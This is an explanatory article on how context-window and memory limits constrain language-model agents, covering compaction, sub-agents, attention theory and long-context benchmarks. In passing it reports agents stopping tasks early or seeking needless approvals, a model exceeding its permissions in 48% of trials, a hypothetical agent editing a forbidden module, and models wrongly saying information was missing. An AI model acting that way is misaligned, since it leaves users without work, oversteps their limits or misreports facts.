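# Context-Window and Memory Limits of Language-Model Agents, and How Far They Constrain Autonomy

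## How agents work within a context window, and what is disputed

A large language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which act through tools such as a command line or a web browser, take in the results, and act again. Some runs now last for days. But every model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long job generates far more. Agents get past the limit by summarising their history, keeping notes in files, or passing parts of the work to other agents, and each of these methods can lose information. Researchers and forecasters disagree about how much that loss restricts what agents can do without human help.

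### Tokens and the context window

Models process text in tokens, which can be single characters, whole short words or pieces of longer ones. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 Gemini tokens equal 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the instructions, any documents, the history of the work so far, and the output the model is still producing.

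The leading models have converged on context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of 1 million, which Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, equates to about 1,500 A4 pages in *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000, of which input can fill at most 922,000, according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same limits for the preceding version. Google's Gemini 4 models have 1,048,576 tokens for input and output combined, according to AI Toolbox (2026), a maker of browser extensions. In Google's own app, the window depends on the subscription, and users without one get 32,000 tokens.

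The typical maximum context window has hardly changed in more than two years. The developer Simon Willison, in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, recorded 1,048,576 input tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in March 2024, the same as Gemini 4 has today. More models now reach that size, and at lower prices. When Anthropic released a million-token version of Claude Sonnet 4 in public beta in August 2025, it charged double the input price for prompts above 200,000 tokens. By March 2026 it charged its standard rate across the whole window of Claude Opus 4.6.

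Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also reached million-token context windows early. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1M did so in January 2025, and Meta claimed 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout that spring. Better open-weight models have since replaced both. Running a model at such lengths on one's own hardware is difficult. Willison noted that the larger Qwen2.5-1M model, though small by industry standards, needed at least 320 gigabytes of graphics memory to process a million tokens.

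### Advertised and effective context

A model that accepts a million tokens may not use them well. Effective context is the length of input up to which a model performs a given task to a stated standard, and it is often much shorter than the window. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, wrote in January 2025 that every model seemed to get confused once users gave it more than about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. That June, a commenter on the forum Hacker News coined the phrase "context rot" for the decline in output quality as input grows, and said it began at around 100,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5. Willison collected both remarks, which are users' impressions of models that developers have long since replaced. Controlled experiments measure the effect better.

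A model's effective context also varies with the task, and even with the wording of the request. When Anthropic tested Claude 2.1 in 2023 on questions about one sentence buried deep in a long document within its context window, the model scored 27%. The score rose to 98% when Anthropic added a line to the end of the prompt that started the answer with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:".

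### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop. The harness first sends the model standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's task. The model produces text, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run a test. The harness carries out the request, appends the request and its result to the history, and sends the model the whole history again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of requesting another tool, or when the harness stops it.

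The model keeps nothing between these calls. Its parameters stay fixed while it works, so its only information about earlier calls is what the harness puts into the input. If the harness leaves out the twelfth message, the model has no access to it.

According to *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, each new request sends the earlier messages back to the model, along with the "thinking blocks" that hold its intermediate reasoning. The system checks whether the earlier conversation has been altered and can reject the request if it has. A developer who wants to change the instructions partway through should therefore add the new ones at the end.

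Repeating the history makes agents read far more than they write. Across the nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis counted 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Long documents in the test tasks account for some of that, but one would also expect a high ratio from a loop that keeps resending the same text.

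### A job of 400 steps

If each step of a job adds 2,500 tokens to the history (a short passage of reasoning, a command and its output), the history fills a million-token window after 400 steps.

By the time its context reaches a million tokens, the model has processed 200.5 million in total. It processes 2,500 tokens on the first call, 5,000 on the second, 7,500 on the third, and so on up to a million on the 400th, which adds up to 2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 400). This sum grows with the square of the number of steps, so a window twice as large would allow twice as many steps but require the model to process about four times as many tokens.

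Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for its top public model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so the job would cost about $1,600 in input alone. Caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the results of the model's computation on earlier text, and when the next request opens with exactly the same text, the model only has to process what is new. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for reading from the cache. The 400 steps then cost about $40 for the old text and $8 for the new, excluding any fee for writing to the cache and the charge for the model's output.

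Discounts of this size are recent. Google's first caching offer, in May 2024, only halved the price of repeated text and added an hourly storage fee. OpenAI cut its price for cached tokens from $1.00 to $0.40 per million with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Caching makes long histories affordable, but a cached token takes up as much of the window as any other. Keeping histories short can also still save money. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, costs double for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens, according to TrustList. The agent in the example would cross that threshold at step 109, and about nine tenths of the old text it re-reads would be charged at the higher rate. It would hit the input limit after step 368.

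### Three ways past the limit

Google Cloud's *Long context* lists techniques that developers adopted when windows were small, such as summarising old content, moving text into a searchable database and filtering out what seems unnecessary. It now recommends starting by putting everything into the window. This is reasonable for analysing a long contract, but it does not help with an agent whose history grows at every step. Such agents rely on later versions of the same techniques.

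Compaction replaces the accumulated history with a shorter version, usually a model-written summary, from which the agent continues. The commenter who coined "context rot" was already doing this by hand, asking for a summary at intervals and giving it to a fresh instance of the model. Compaction reduces the amount the agent has to read as well as the space its history takes up. If the agent in the example compacted its history to 10,000 tokens after every 100 steps, it would read about 54 million tokens over the whole job instead of 200 million. However, the summary has to be written before anyone knows what the later steps will require. Long jobs have a further problem because the second summary is partly a summary of the first.

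External memory is information that the agent stores outside the window and can read back later, such as a file of notes, a list of remaining tasks, or a database. The most common form for large collections of text is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for passages related to the current question and adds them to the model's input. Google's *Long context* attributes the method's rapid adoption to small context windows. External memory in principle deletes nothing, but the agent has to write down the right things and look for them at the right moment, and it may have no reason to search for a fact if its window contains no trace of it.

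A sub-agent takes on part of another agent's task and works on it in a separate window. A planner could have ten workers each read 500,000 tokens of source code and return a 2,000-token report. The workers would read 5 million tokens in total, but the planner's own history would grow by only about 20,000. Anthropic reports that in its testing Claude Fable 5.2 could coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents". Such a group can read far more than one window holds, but each model in it can still take in only one window's worth at a time. Information can be lost when the planner leaves something the worker needs out of the assignment, and again when the worker condenses its findings.

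The harm a bad summary does depends on where the omitted information was stored. Suppose a coding agent has spent three hours repairing a program. The edited files and test results are on disk, so the agent can read them again after compaction. The user's request in the first message to leave the payment module alone exists only in the context, and so do the reasons for abandoning two earlier approaches, unless someone wrote them down. If the summary omits those reasons, the agent may waste an hour repeating a failed attempt. It may also change the payment module if the summary omits the request, and nothing in the files will show that the user had forbidden this.

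### What autonomy means

Autonomy here means the length and difficulty of the jobs an agent can finish to the required standard without human help while following its instructions. An agent can be good at finishing the work and bad at following instructions, or the reverse.

According to Anthropic's developer guide, Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes stops long tasks before the work is done, either listing what remains or giving up at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often when developers set the model to spend less effort. The guide also includes a remedy for agents that ask for unnecessary approvals.

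OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on one test, but the published description does not specify whether the model had to keep to its permissions after hundreds of steps or a compaction.

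All of these failures, including stopping early and overstepping permissions, can happen while the agent's instructions are still entirely in its context window. So a failure in a long run does not by itself show that the context window was the cause.

### The disputed argument

The case for thinking that context limits will hold agents back has four links:

1. Long jobs exceed the effective context of the models that work on them.
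2. Every way round the limit loses information.
3. The lost information causes agents to fail, by leaving the work unfinished or by breaking a rule.
4. Context limits therefore cap autonomy in the near term.

Simple arithmetic is strong evidence that long jobs outgrow the window. If each step in the example took 30 seconds, the agent would fill a million tokens in three hours and twenty minutes, and a two-day run would produce more than fourteen windows of history. Experiments that give models the same task at different input lengths can help test whether jobs outgrow effective context much sooner than that. Theory is also relevant because it explains why processing long inputs takes so much computation.

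The workarounds lose information, since a summary that kept everything would rarely be much shorter than the original. This matters only if the job still needs what was lost. Mathematical results can establish how short a summary or message can be if it must still answer every question that might come up later. Real jobs usually need less than that, because most of an agent's history is command output that nobody will need again. Experiments with summaries, notes and sub-agents show what is lost on particular tasks.

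The hardest step to establish is that losing information causes an agent to fail. The best evidence comes from controlled experiments in which the same agent attempts the same task with and without its full history. Records of real sessions show which mistakes happen in ordinary use, but rarely whether the agent would have made them anyway. A successful large demonstration project shows that an agent can lose information and still finish, perhaps because it could recover what it needed from disk. It does not show how many similar attempts failed. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude Fable 5.2 can run ambiguous engineering work "for days", but gives no failure rate.

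The conclusion about a cap is a forecast. Unlike the other three claims, it rests on trends in the length of task that agents complete, and on forecasters' arguments about whether those trends can continue without models that retain what they learn from their work. It could be wrong even if the other three claims are right. Agents might fail more often after each compaction and still finish longer jobs every year, if models and harnesses improve faster than the losses accumulate. The cap could also apply to only one part of autonomy. Finished work tends to be saved on disk, where an agent can find it again, but a user's instructions are often only in the conversation. An agent that compacts its history many times might therefore complete the job but break rules the user set.

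## Theoretical limits on long contexts, summaries and messages

Theory addresses two parts of the argument that context limits hold agents back. It explains why language models have difficulty processing long inputs, and it proves that a summary, or a message from one agent to another, cannot contain more information about a question than the text it came from.

### How attention works

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers, usually several dozen. Attention is the step in each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. For each token, it works as follows:

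1. The layer computes three new lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query describes what the token needs, the key describes what it offers to later tokens, and the value holds the information it passes on.
2. The layer multiplies the token's query by the key of every token so far, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives each of those tokens a score, which is high when its key matches the query.
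3. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token's weight is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the tokens.
4. The layer multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Each layer has many units, called heads, that do this in parallel, and each head learns its own way of matching queries to keys. In a coding agent, one head might link a function's name to the line that defines it.

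### The cost in computation

In causal attention, each token is scored against itself and every earlier token, so the thousandth token needs 1,000 scores. An input of N tokens therefore needs N(N + 1)/2 scores per head and layer. That is about 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens, so an input 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as many scores.

This growth remains even with caching. Caching saves the provider from recomputing the keys and values of old text, but the model still has to match each new token against all of them. In the 400-step job described earlier, the last step adds as many tokens as the first but needs about 800 times as many scores.

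Outside attention, the model uses the same amount of computation per token regardless of input length. Attention's share of the total therefore grows with the input, from a small part for short inputs to the largest part for very long ones.

### The cost in memory

The stored keys and values are known as the key-value cache. Each token adds one key and one value for every key-value head in every layer, so the memory needed is:

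bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes of key-value cache per token. A single conversation of a million tokens therefore needs about 246 gigabytes, of which an 80-gigabyte graphics processor could hold about a third. With standard attention, the processor also has to read the whole cache for every token the model writes.

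Developers have greatly reduced this memory use. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2026) reports that its models need about 2% as much memory at a million tokens as a common baseline with 8 heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number. In the example, that would be 5 gigabytes instead of 246. DeepSeek (2026) reports that its later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, needs only 890 bytes per token, or 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens, plus a small fixed-size cache for the most recent text. The company's first model needed 437 times as many bytes per token.

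These savings come from making each cache entry smaller, storing fewer entries, and sharing entries between layers, and their effects multiply. V4.1-Flash stores most of its cache at about 4 bits per number and merges pairs of tokens in half of its layers. Only 4 of its 40 layers compute their own long-range entries, and most of the other layers reuse them.

### Sparse attention

Sparse attention reduces computation by applying full attention to only a few tokens. In some layers of the larger V4 model, DeepSeek merges every 4 tokens into one entry, which leaves 250,000 entries for a million tokens. A scoring step that takes little compute ranks them, and the model then applies attention to the 1,024 highest-scoring entries, or 0.4%. In other layers, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and applies attention to all of the roughly 7,800 entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest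 128 tokens uncompressed.

V4.1-Flash, which has a similar design, uses only a quarter more computation to write a token after a million tokens than after 4,000, if low-precision operations are counted as proportionally less computation. The growth in attention computation is mostly no longer an obstacle within a million tokens, at least for this model.

Compression may worsen recall. An entry that merges 128 tokens may not preserve an exact file name, and the ranking step may miss an entry that matters. DeepSeek found that V4's retrieval was stable up to 128,000 tokens and declined visibly after that. The test does not separate the effect of compression from the effect of length, which can also hurt models with full attention. Smaller caches do not always bring lower scores. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, the base version of V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 and that of V4-Flash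 44.7, although V4.1-Flash's cache is only a quarter of the size. However, V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many parameters and better training data, which could hide a loss from compression.

### Linear attention and fixed-size memory

Linear attention goes further and stops storing separate entries. It leaves out the softmax, which allows the model to add up the products of keys and values as it reads. The sum is a table of numbers, called the state, that stays the same size however long the input is:

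new state = old state + key × value

output = state × query

The computation per token is now constant, but the model stores everything it has read in the same table, so new entries interfere with old ones. Newer versions add rules for erasing or correcting old entries, which reduces the interference but also biases the table toward recent text.

A model with a fixed-size state cannot recall everything from an arbitrarily long context. Suppose the context contains n independent facts, each taking one of V equally likely values. Storing them takes n × log₂V bits, so a state of B bits can hold at most B / log₂V of them. As n grows, the share of facts the model can recall must eventually fall.

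Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, proves a version of this result that allows for errors. Zhou presents it as a conflict between three properties: constant computation per token, constant memory size, and recall that grows in proportion to input length. The count above does not depend on computation per token, so extra computation could not give such recall to a model whose only record of the past is a fixed-size state. An earlier paper, *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), found the same trade-off. It reports that larger states gave better recall within each design it tested, and proves a minimum state size for exact recall.

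Real models recall far less than this limit allows. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained small models to memorise random pairs of tokens. The models could retrieve about one pair for every 32 to 36 numbers in the state. The researchers predicted that one layer of the size used in their language models could retrieve about 3,600 pairs. When they trained single layers on 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens, the two designs retrieved 3,442 and 3,018 pairs. By the count above, a state of that size could hold about 140,000 values at 16 bits per number.

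Hybrid models combine different kinds of layers, such as standard and linear attention. If 15 of the 60 layers in the memory example kept standard attention and the other 45 used linear attention, the cache for a million tokens would shrink from 246 gigabytes to about 61. The cache would still grow with the context's length, but those 15 layers could look up any earlier token exactly. *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention*, a 2025 paper, combines fixed-state layers with sparse attention for the same reason.

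### Dilution

Even a model that stores every token may fail to use the right one. Softmax weights add up to 1, so every token added to the context takes some weight from the others. Suppose one token is relevant and its score is 10 points higher than the scores of all the others, which are equal. Its weight among N tokens is then:

e^10 / (e^10 + N − 1), where e^10 ≈ 22,026

The relevant token gets 69% of the attention weight in a context of 10,000 tokens, but about 2% in a context of a million. About 98% of the head's output then comes from irrelevant tokens.

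Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that in any ordinary transformer whose heads cover the whole input, every token's attention weight must shrink towards zero as the input grows. A trained model has fixed parameters and a finite vocabulary, so its attention scores always lie between some minimum m and maximum M. For an input of N tokens, the softmax numerator is then at most e^M and the denominator is at least N × e^m, so no token's weight can exceed e^(M − m) / N.

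How soon this matters depends on the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two small Google models, Gemma 2B and 7B, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average gap was just under 6. At that gap, a single token could get at most about 7% of the weight among 4,000 tokens and 0.03% among a million. But the widest gap in the 2B model was 14.8, which would allow a token up to about 72% among a million, and the widest in the 7B model was 32.7, at which dilution would be negligible. So the theorem does not show that every head fails within today's context windows. But these percentages are upper limits, because they assume that all the other tokens have the lowest possible score. An agent's history often contains close competitors, such as five old versions of the file it is editing.

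Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed dilution directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to pick out the document that answers a query from 256 documents at a time, then tested it on 500 to 10,000 documents (about a million tokens at the upper end). As the number of documents grew, the relevant document's share of the attention output in the layer where the model selected its answer fell from 0.91 to 0.01, and accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

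Dilution was only part of the reason. A conventional search model, which encodes each document separately and so cannot suffer from dilution, fell from 95.5% to 20.2% on the same test, because larger collections contained more documents similar to the right one. The language model was also working with about 40 times as many documents as in its training. The result is good evidence that dilution occurs, but it does not establish how badly dilution affects a model trained at full length.

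### What models can do about dilution

A model can offset dilution by widening the gaps between scores. In the example, the relevant token would keep its 69% weight among a million tokens if its advantage grew from 10 to 14.6. Training can produce such gaps, and developers can also build them in. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, a 2025 paper, proposes multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length. An advantage of 10 among 10,000 tokens then becomes 15 among a million, and the relevant token's weight rises from 69% to 77%.

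*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right amount of sharpening depends on how many competing tokens have scores close to the highest. With too little sharpening, the model cannot separate them, and with too much, it puts nearly all the weight on very few tokens, which is a problem when the answer depends on many parts of the context. This dependence on the scores also helps explain why earlier theories recommended different scaling rules. For example, *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) finds that sharpening should scale with the logarithm of the context length under one model of how scores are distributed, and with the square root of that logarithm under another.

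Another remedy is to attend to fewer entries. V4.1-Flash applies full attention to 512 selected entries and 128 recent ones, however long the context is. Among 640 entries, one that scores 10 higher than the rest gets 97% of the weight. The difficulty is then in selecting the right entries, since any entry left out gets no weight.

Gollapudi and colleagues tried both remedies. Scaling the scores and shortlisting 256 documents raised accuracy at a million tokens from 0.2% to 20.0%, nearly matching the search model. Much of the damage from dilution could therefore be repaired, at least in this small model, but similar documents remained hard to tell apart.

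### Few long examples to learn from

Models also get little training on long inputs. DeepSeek began training V4 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million. It trained V4.1-Flash on sequences of 64,000 tokens for the first 34 trillion of its 45 trillion training tokens, then switched to sequences of a million.

A million-token training sequence rarely contains a document that long. DeepSeek packs several documents into one sequence and blocks attention between them, so the model can learn long-distance connections only from long documents. Most of the scientific papers and technical reports that DeepSeek sought out as long training material are far shorter than a million tokens.

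Ordinary text also seldom requires exact recall over long distances. Lindqvist and Orvieto counted how often a token completed a rare pair that had already appeared in the same passage, a case where looking back helps. Only 1.7% of tokens did, and only about 0.3% did so when the earlier pair was more than 500 tokens back.

This shortage appears to be part of why linear attention does badly at recall. In one test, Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the answer to a question in the accompanying document and prompted models with the four words before the answer. A model with standard attention produced the changed answer 73.8% of the time, and one with linear attention 60.3%. They then repeated sentences within training texts and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. Doing this in the last fifth of training brought linear models level with a normally trained standard model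 on distant rare pairs, though it slightly reduced their general language ability. These were small models with contexts of 4,096 tokens, but the result suggests that some poor recall is due more to training than to design.

### Why a summary cannot add information

A different limit applies when an agent summarises its history or sends a message. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, derive this limit from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory.

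Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C the full context, and M a summary or message that an agent writes from C. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains for a reader who knows C. Their difference, I(Y; C), is the information that C carries about Y.

One can add up the information in C and M together in either order:

I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C)

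I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M)

The agent wrote M from C alone, so M tells a reader who already has C nothing new about Y, and I(Y; M | C) is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives:

I(Y; C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M)

The last term cannot be negative, so I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). It equals the information about the answer that the summary lost, which a reader of the summary could still gain by going back to the context.

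Suppose a fault lies in one of eight files, all equally likely, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. If the history identifies the file, it carries all 3 bits. A summary that records only that the fault is in one of the four database files carries 1 bit, and an agent with no other information will pick the right file a quarter of the time.

Tran and Kiela make the same point in terms of errors. An agent with the full context could always write the summary itself and then do what an agent given only the summary would do. Its lowest possible error rate therefore cannot be higher than that agent's.

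The argument assumes that the message contains nothing from outside C. A sub-agent that runs a test or opens a new document adds information, which the inequality does not rule out. The argument also compares an agent that has the summary with one that has all of C. When a job no longer fits in the context window, no agent can have all of C, so the practical choice is between different ways of omitting information.

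### When a shorter text works better

The inequality describes the best possible use of a text, and models often fall short of that. Tran and Kiela represent a model that uses its context badly as one that receives only a degraded version of C, with some relevant information missing or hard to recover. The degraded version and the message both derive from C, so neither can carry more information than C does, but the theorem does not determine which of the two carries more.

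A model that reads a full history of 800,000 tokens might overlook a crucial fact 30% of the time. If a summary keeps the fact 90% of the time and the model always notices it in the shorter text, summarising raises the success rate from 70% to 90%. For the same reason, Tran and Kiela predict that several agents can match or beat a single agent that uses its context badly enough. Their own experiments and others test this prediction.

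Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, describe this as a trade-off. They first show that a group of agents that could send messages of unlimited length could reproduce anything a single agent does, simply by passing on the whole context. Any difference due to messages must therefore come from shortening them. They then express the gain from a message as:

gain = context removed − β × relevant information lost

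Here β is a weight that they expect to be larger for more capable models, which cope better with clutter and so have more to lose from missing information. If they are right, better models should benefit less from splitting up a job to shorten contexts. However, the formula measures gain in bits and counts any removed text as a benefit, even harmless text, so it cannot by itself predict how many more tasks a group of agents will complete.

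Yu and colleagues also point out that a message can contain everything the next agent needs but omit something a later agent needs. A planner that passes work along a chain faces this risk at every step.

### Repeated summaries

An agent that repeatedly summarises its history can lose some information each time. If a fact exists only in the context, and each summary keeps it with probability p when the previous one did, the fact survives k summaries with probability p^k. At p = 0.95, it has about a 36% chance of surviving 20 summaries. The two-day job described earlier would fill more than 14 windows, and the fact has a 49% chance of surviving 14 summaries.

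Small improvements in how reliably each summary retains a fact make a large difference over many summaries. At p = 0.99, a fact has an 82% chance of surviving 20 summaries. To raise that chance to 95%, each summary would have to retain the fact about 99.7% of the time.

The formula assumes that each summary is equally likely to lose a fact, which may be too pessimistic. A fact that survives one summary may be prominent enough to survive all the later ones. If the first summary loses 5% of facts and later ones lose none, 95% survive however often the agent summarises. Summaries could also introduce errors worse than omissions. For example, "do not edit the payment module unless the tests fail" might become "do not edit the payment module", and every later summary would repeat the mistake.

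The calculation fails if the agent can read the fact again from a file. The inequality holds when each summary depends only on the one before it, but an agent that rereads the file can bring back into its context information that the previous summary left out.

Suppose each summary still drops the fact 5% of the time, but an agent that has lost it has a 50% chance of finding it again in its notes file before the next summary. The chance that the fact is in the context then settles at about 95%, instead of falling to 36% after 20 summaries. Even with a 10% chance of finding it, the figure after 20 summaries is about 70%. If the harness inserts the notes file into every new context, the chance is 100%. These figures all assume that the fact is in the file.

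### How large the losses are

None of these arguments gives the size of the loss on a real task. The data processing inequality allows the loss to be zero. For example, if an agent only needs to know which test failed, one line can replace 50,000 tokens of test output. The limit on fixed-size memory matters only when a job requires more facts than the memory can hold, and dilution depends on score gaps that developers of the leading models do not usually publish. The 95% in the calculation about repeated summaries is an assumption. The true rate probably differs between a fact that the agent uses at every step and an instruction that the user gave once, three days earlier.

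## Experiments on how models use long inputs and growing histories

Experiments can measure how much performance models lose as their input grows, which theory leaves open. Most keep the task the same and vary the amount of text around it. The earliest experiments gave a model one long document and asked it a question about the text. Researchers have since also tested agents whose history grows as they work, which is closer to what happens on a long job.

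### Early reading tests

The simplest long-input test is the needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text and asks the model a question that the sentence answers. Recent models rarely fail it. According to the website CodingFleet, GPT-5.5 scores 96% with a single needle in a million tokens, and Gemini 3 scores 99%.

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models did worst when the relevant passage was near the middle of the input. Position now seems to matter less, at least on easy questions. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models, compared 11 positions for the relevant passage and found no notable difference.

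RULER (2024) added harder tasks, such as finding several needles, following a value through a chain of variables, and answering questions from many documents. Its inputs go up to 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of today's largest common window. On one of RULER's question sets, the 2024 model GPT-4o dropped only from 90.4% at 4,000 tokens to 88.2% at 128,000. On a harder set, it fell from 71.2% to 63.2%.

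NoLiMa (2025) removed the wording shared by the question and the needle, which makes the needle easy to spot. For example, to answer which character has been to Helsinki, the model has to find the sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum and know that Kiasma is in Helsinki. Chroma points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge of this kind, so a low score can reflect missing knowledge as well as poor use of the input. NoLiMa's inputs also stop at 32,000 tokens.

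### Why combining facts is harder than finding one

A model can often find a needle, meaning a fact planted in a long input, by matching it to words in the question and ignoring everything else. By contrast, an agent that has to work out which tests have failed more often since Tuesday than before needs every test result in its history, and if it overlooks one, the text contains no sign of the omission.

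Small error rates therefore compound when a task requires many facts. If a model finds each relevant fact 98% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all of 20 facts 67% of the time and all of 50 facts 36% of the time. It still has to combine them correctly.

### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma makes search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models handle long inputs badly. But it published its code, and its tests control for more factors than most earlier tests did. The 18 models it tested included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Qwen3.

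In the main experiment, Chroma wrote eight needles for each of two questions. Some resembled the question closely and others only loosely, as measured by software that compares the meanings of texts. Chroma checked that the irrelevant text did not contain another answer, then varied only the amount of that text for each pair of needle and question. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster for the loosely related needles. The better models could answer the same questions in short inputs, so the questions were not too hard.

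Chroma then added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but do not answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might give advice from a college professor. Agents' own histories contain many such near-matches. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy and adding four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer inputs.

A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about long chat histories. Models answered each question once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering improved both scores but did not close the gap. For Claude models, much of the gap came from questions they declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that two dates were missing from a history that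 contained them.

The short version also removed distractors and the need to search, so the gap does not measure the effect of length alone. It is better seen as the most an agent could gain from summarizing. A real summary would help less, because Chroma knew the question when it selected the 300 tokens, and an agent usually doesn't know the question when it writes a summary.

Some of Chroma's results are hard to explain, and Chroma did not investigate their causes. All 18 models found needles more easily when the essays' sentences were shuffled than when they were in their original order. Models also made mistakes when copying a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro started producing text about a California sheriff.

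### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of length from the difficulty of finding the right passage. They took short arithmetic, general knowledge and programming problems and put filler text between the information and the question. Separately, they asked two small open-weight models to recite each problem, and counted any deviation from the original as a failure.

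With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. In a simpler task, adding up three numbers from a list of 50, the model got 96% right without filler text. When filler lengthened the input to 7,000 tokens, its accuracy fell by 59 percentage points, while its recitation score fell by only 8 points.

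The researchers then removed possible causes one at a time:

- **Distracting content.** They replaced the filler with blank spaces. Llama still lost 48 points on the addition task at 30,000 tokens.
- **Distance.** They put the spaces first, so that the information came right before the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral-7B up to 17.
- **Attention to the filler.** They blocked the models from attending to the filler at all. Llama still lost 50 points on the addition task and Mistral 34.

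The last result rules out dilution of attention as the only cause, since the model could no longer attend to the filler. The remaining difficulty was the gap of 30,000 positions between the information and the question. Du and colleagues suggest that models handle such gaps badly because of how they were trained, which fits the shortage of long training examples.

The study's headline result is a loss of 13.9% to 85%, but the large losses mostly come from the two small models. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics and none on addition, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics. Claude lost 6.0 points on mathematics and 67.6 on general knowledge. The second drop is so isolated that it may have another cause, such as refusals or badly formatted answers. The researchers did not test recitation in these three models, which sometimes refused to do it. The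 study shows that length alone can hurt a model, but it does not establish that length badly hurts the best models.

A simple remedy was to have the model first copy out the relevant information and then answer from that copy alone. On mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%.

### Scores at a million tokens

The most widely reported test at a million tokens is MRCR v2 (multi-round co-reference resolution). For example, a user might ask for a poem about rain eight times during a long conversation, among many requests for poems about snow and stories about rain, and then ask the model to repeat the sixth poem about rain word for word. The model has to tell similar texts apart and keep count. The score is the average similarity between the model's answers and the correct texts, so a score of 76% does not mean that 76% of answers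 were right.

*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) and CodingFleet give these scores for the version with eight needles:

| Model | Input length in tokens | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | up to 1 million | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
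| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% | CodingFleet |

Progress has been fast but uneven. The news site Aigazine reports that earlier Claude models scored about 18.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, slightly higher than in the table. GPT-5.5 doubled GPT-5.4's score. But Opus 4.7 scored less than half of what Opus 4.6 did, which CodingFleet attributes to a deliberate trade-off in favour of honesty. If Opus 4.7 declined to answer when it was unsure, as older Claude models did in Chroma's tests, its score could have fallen without any loss in its ability to find text. It may instead have become worse at this task while improving at others.

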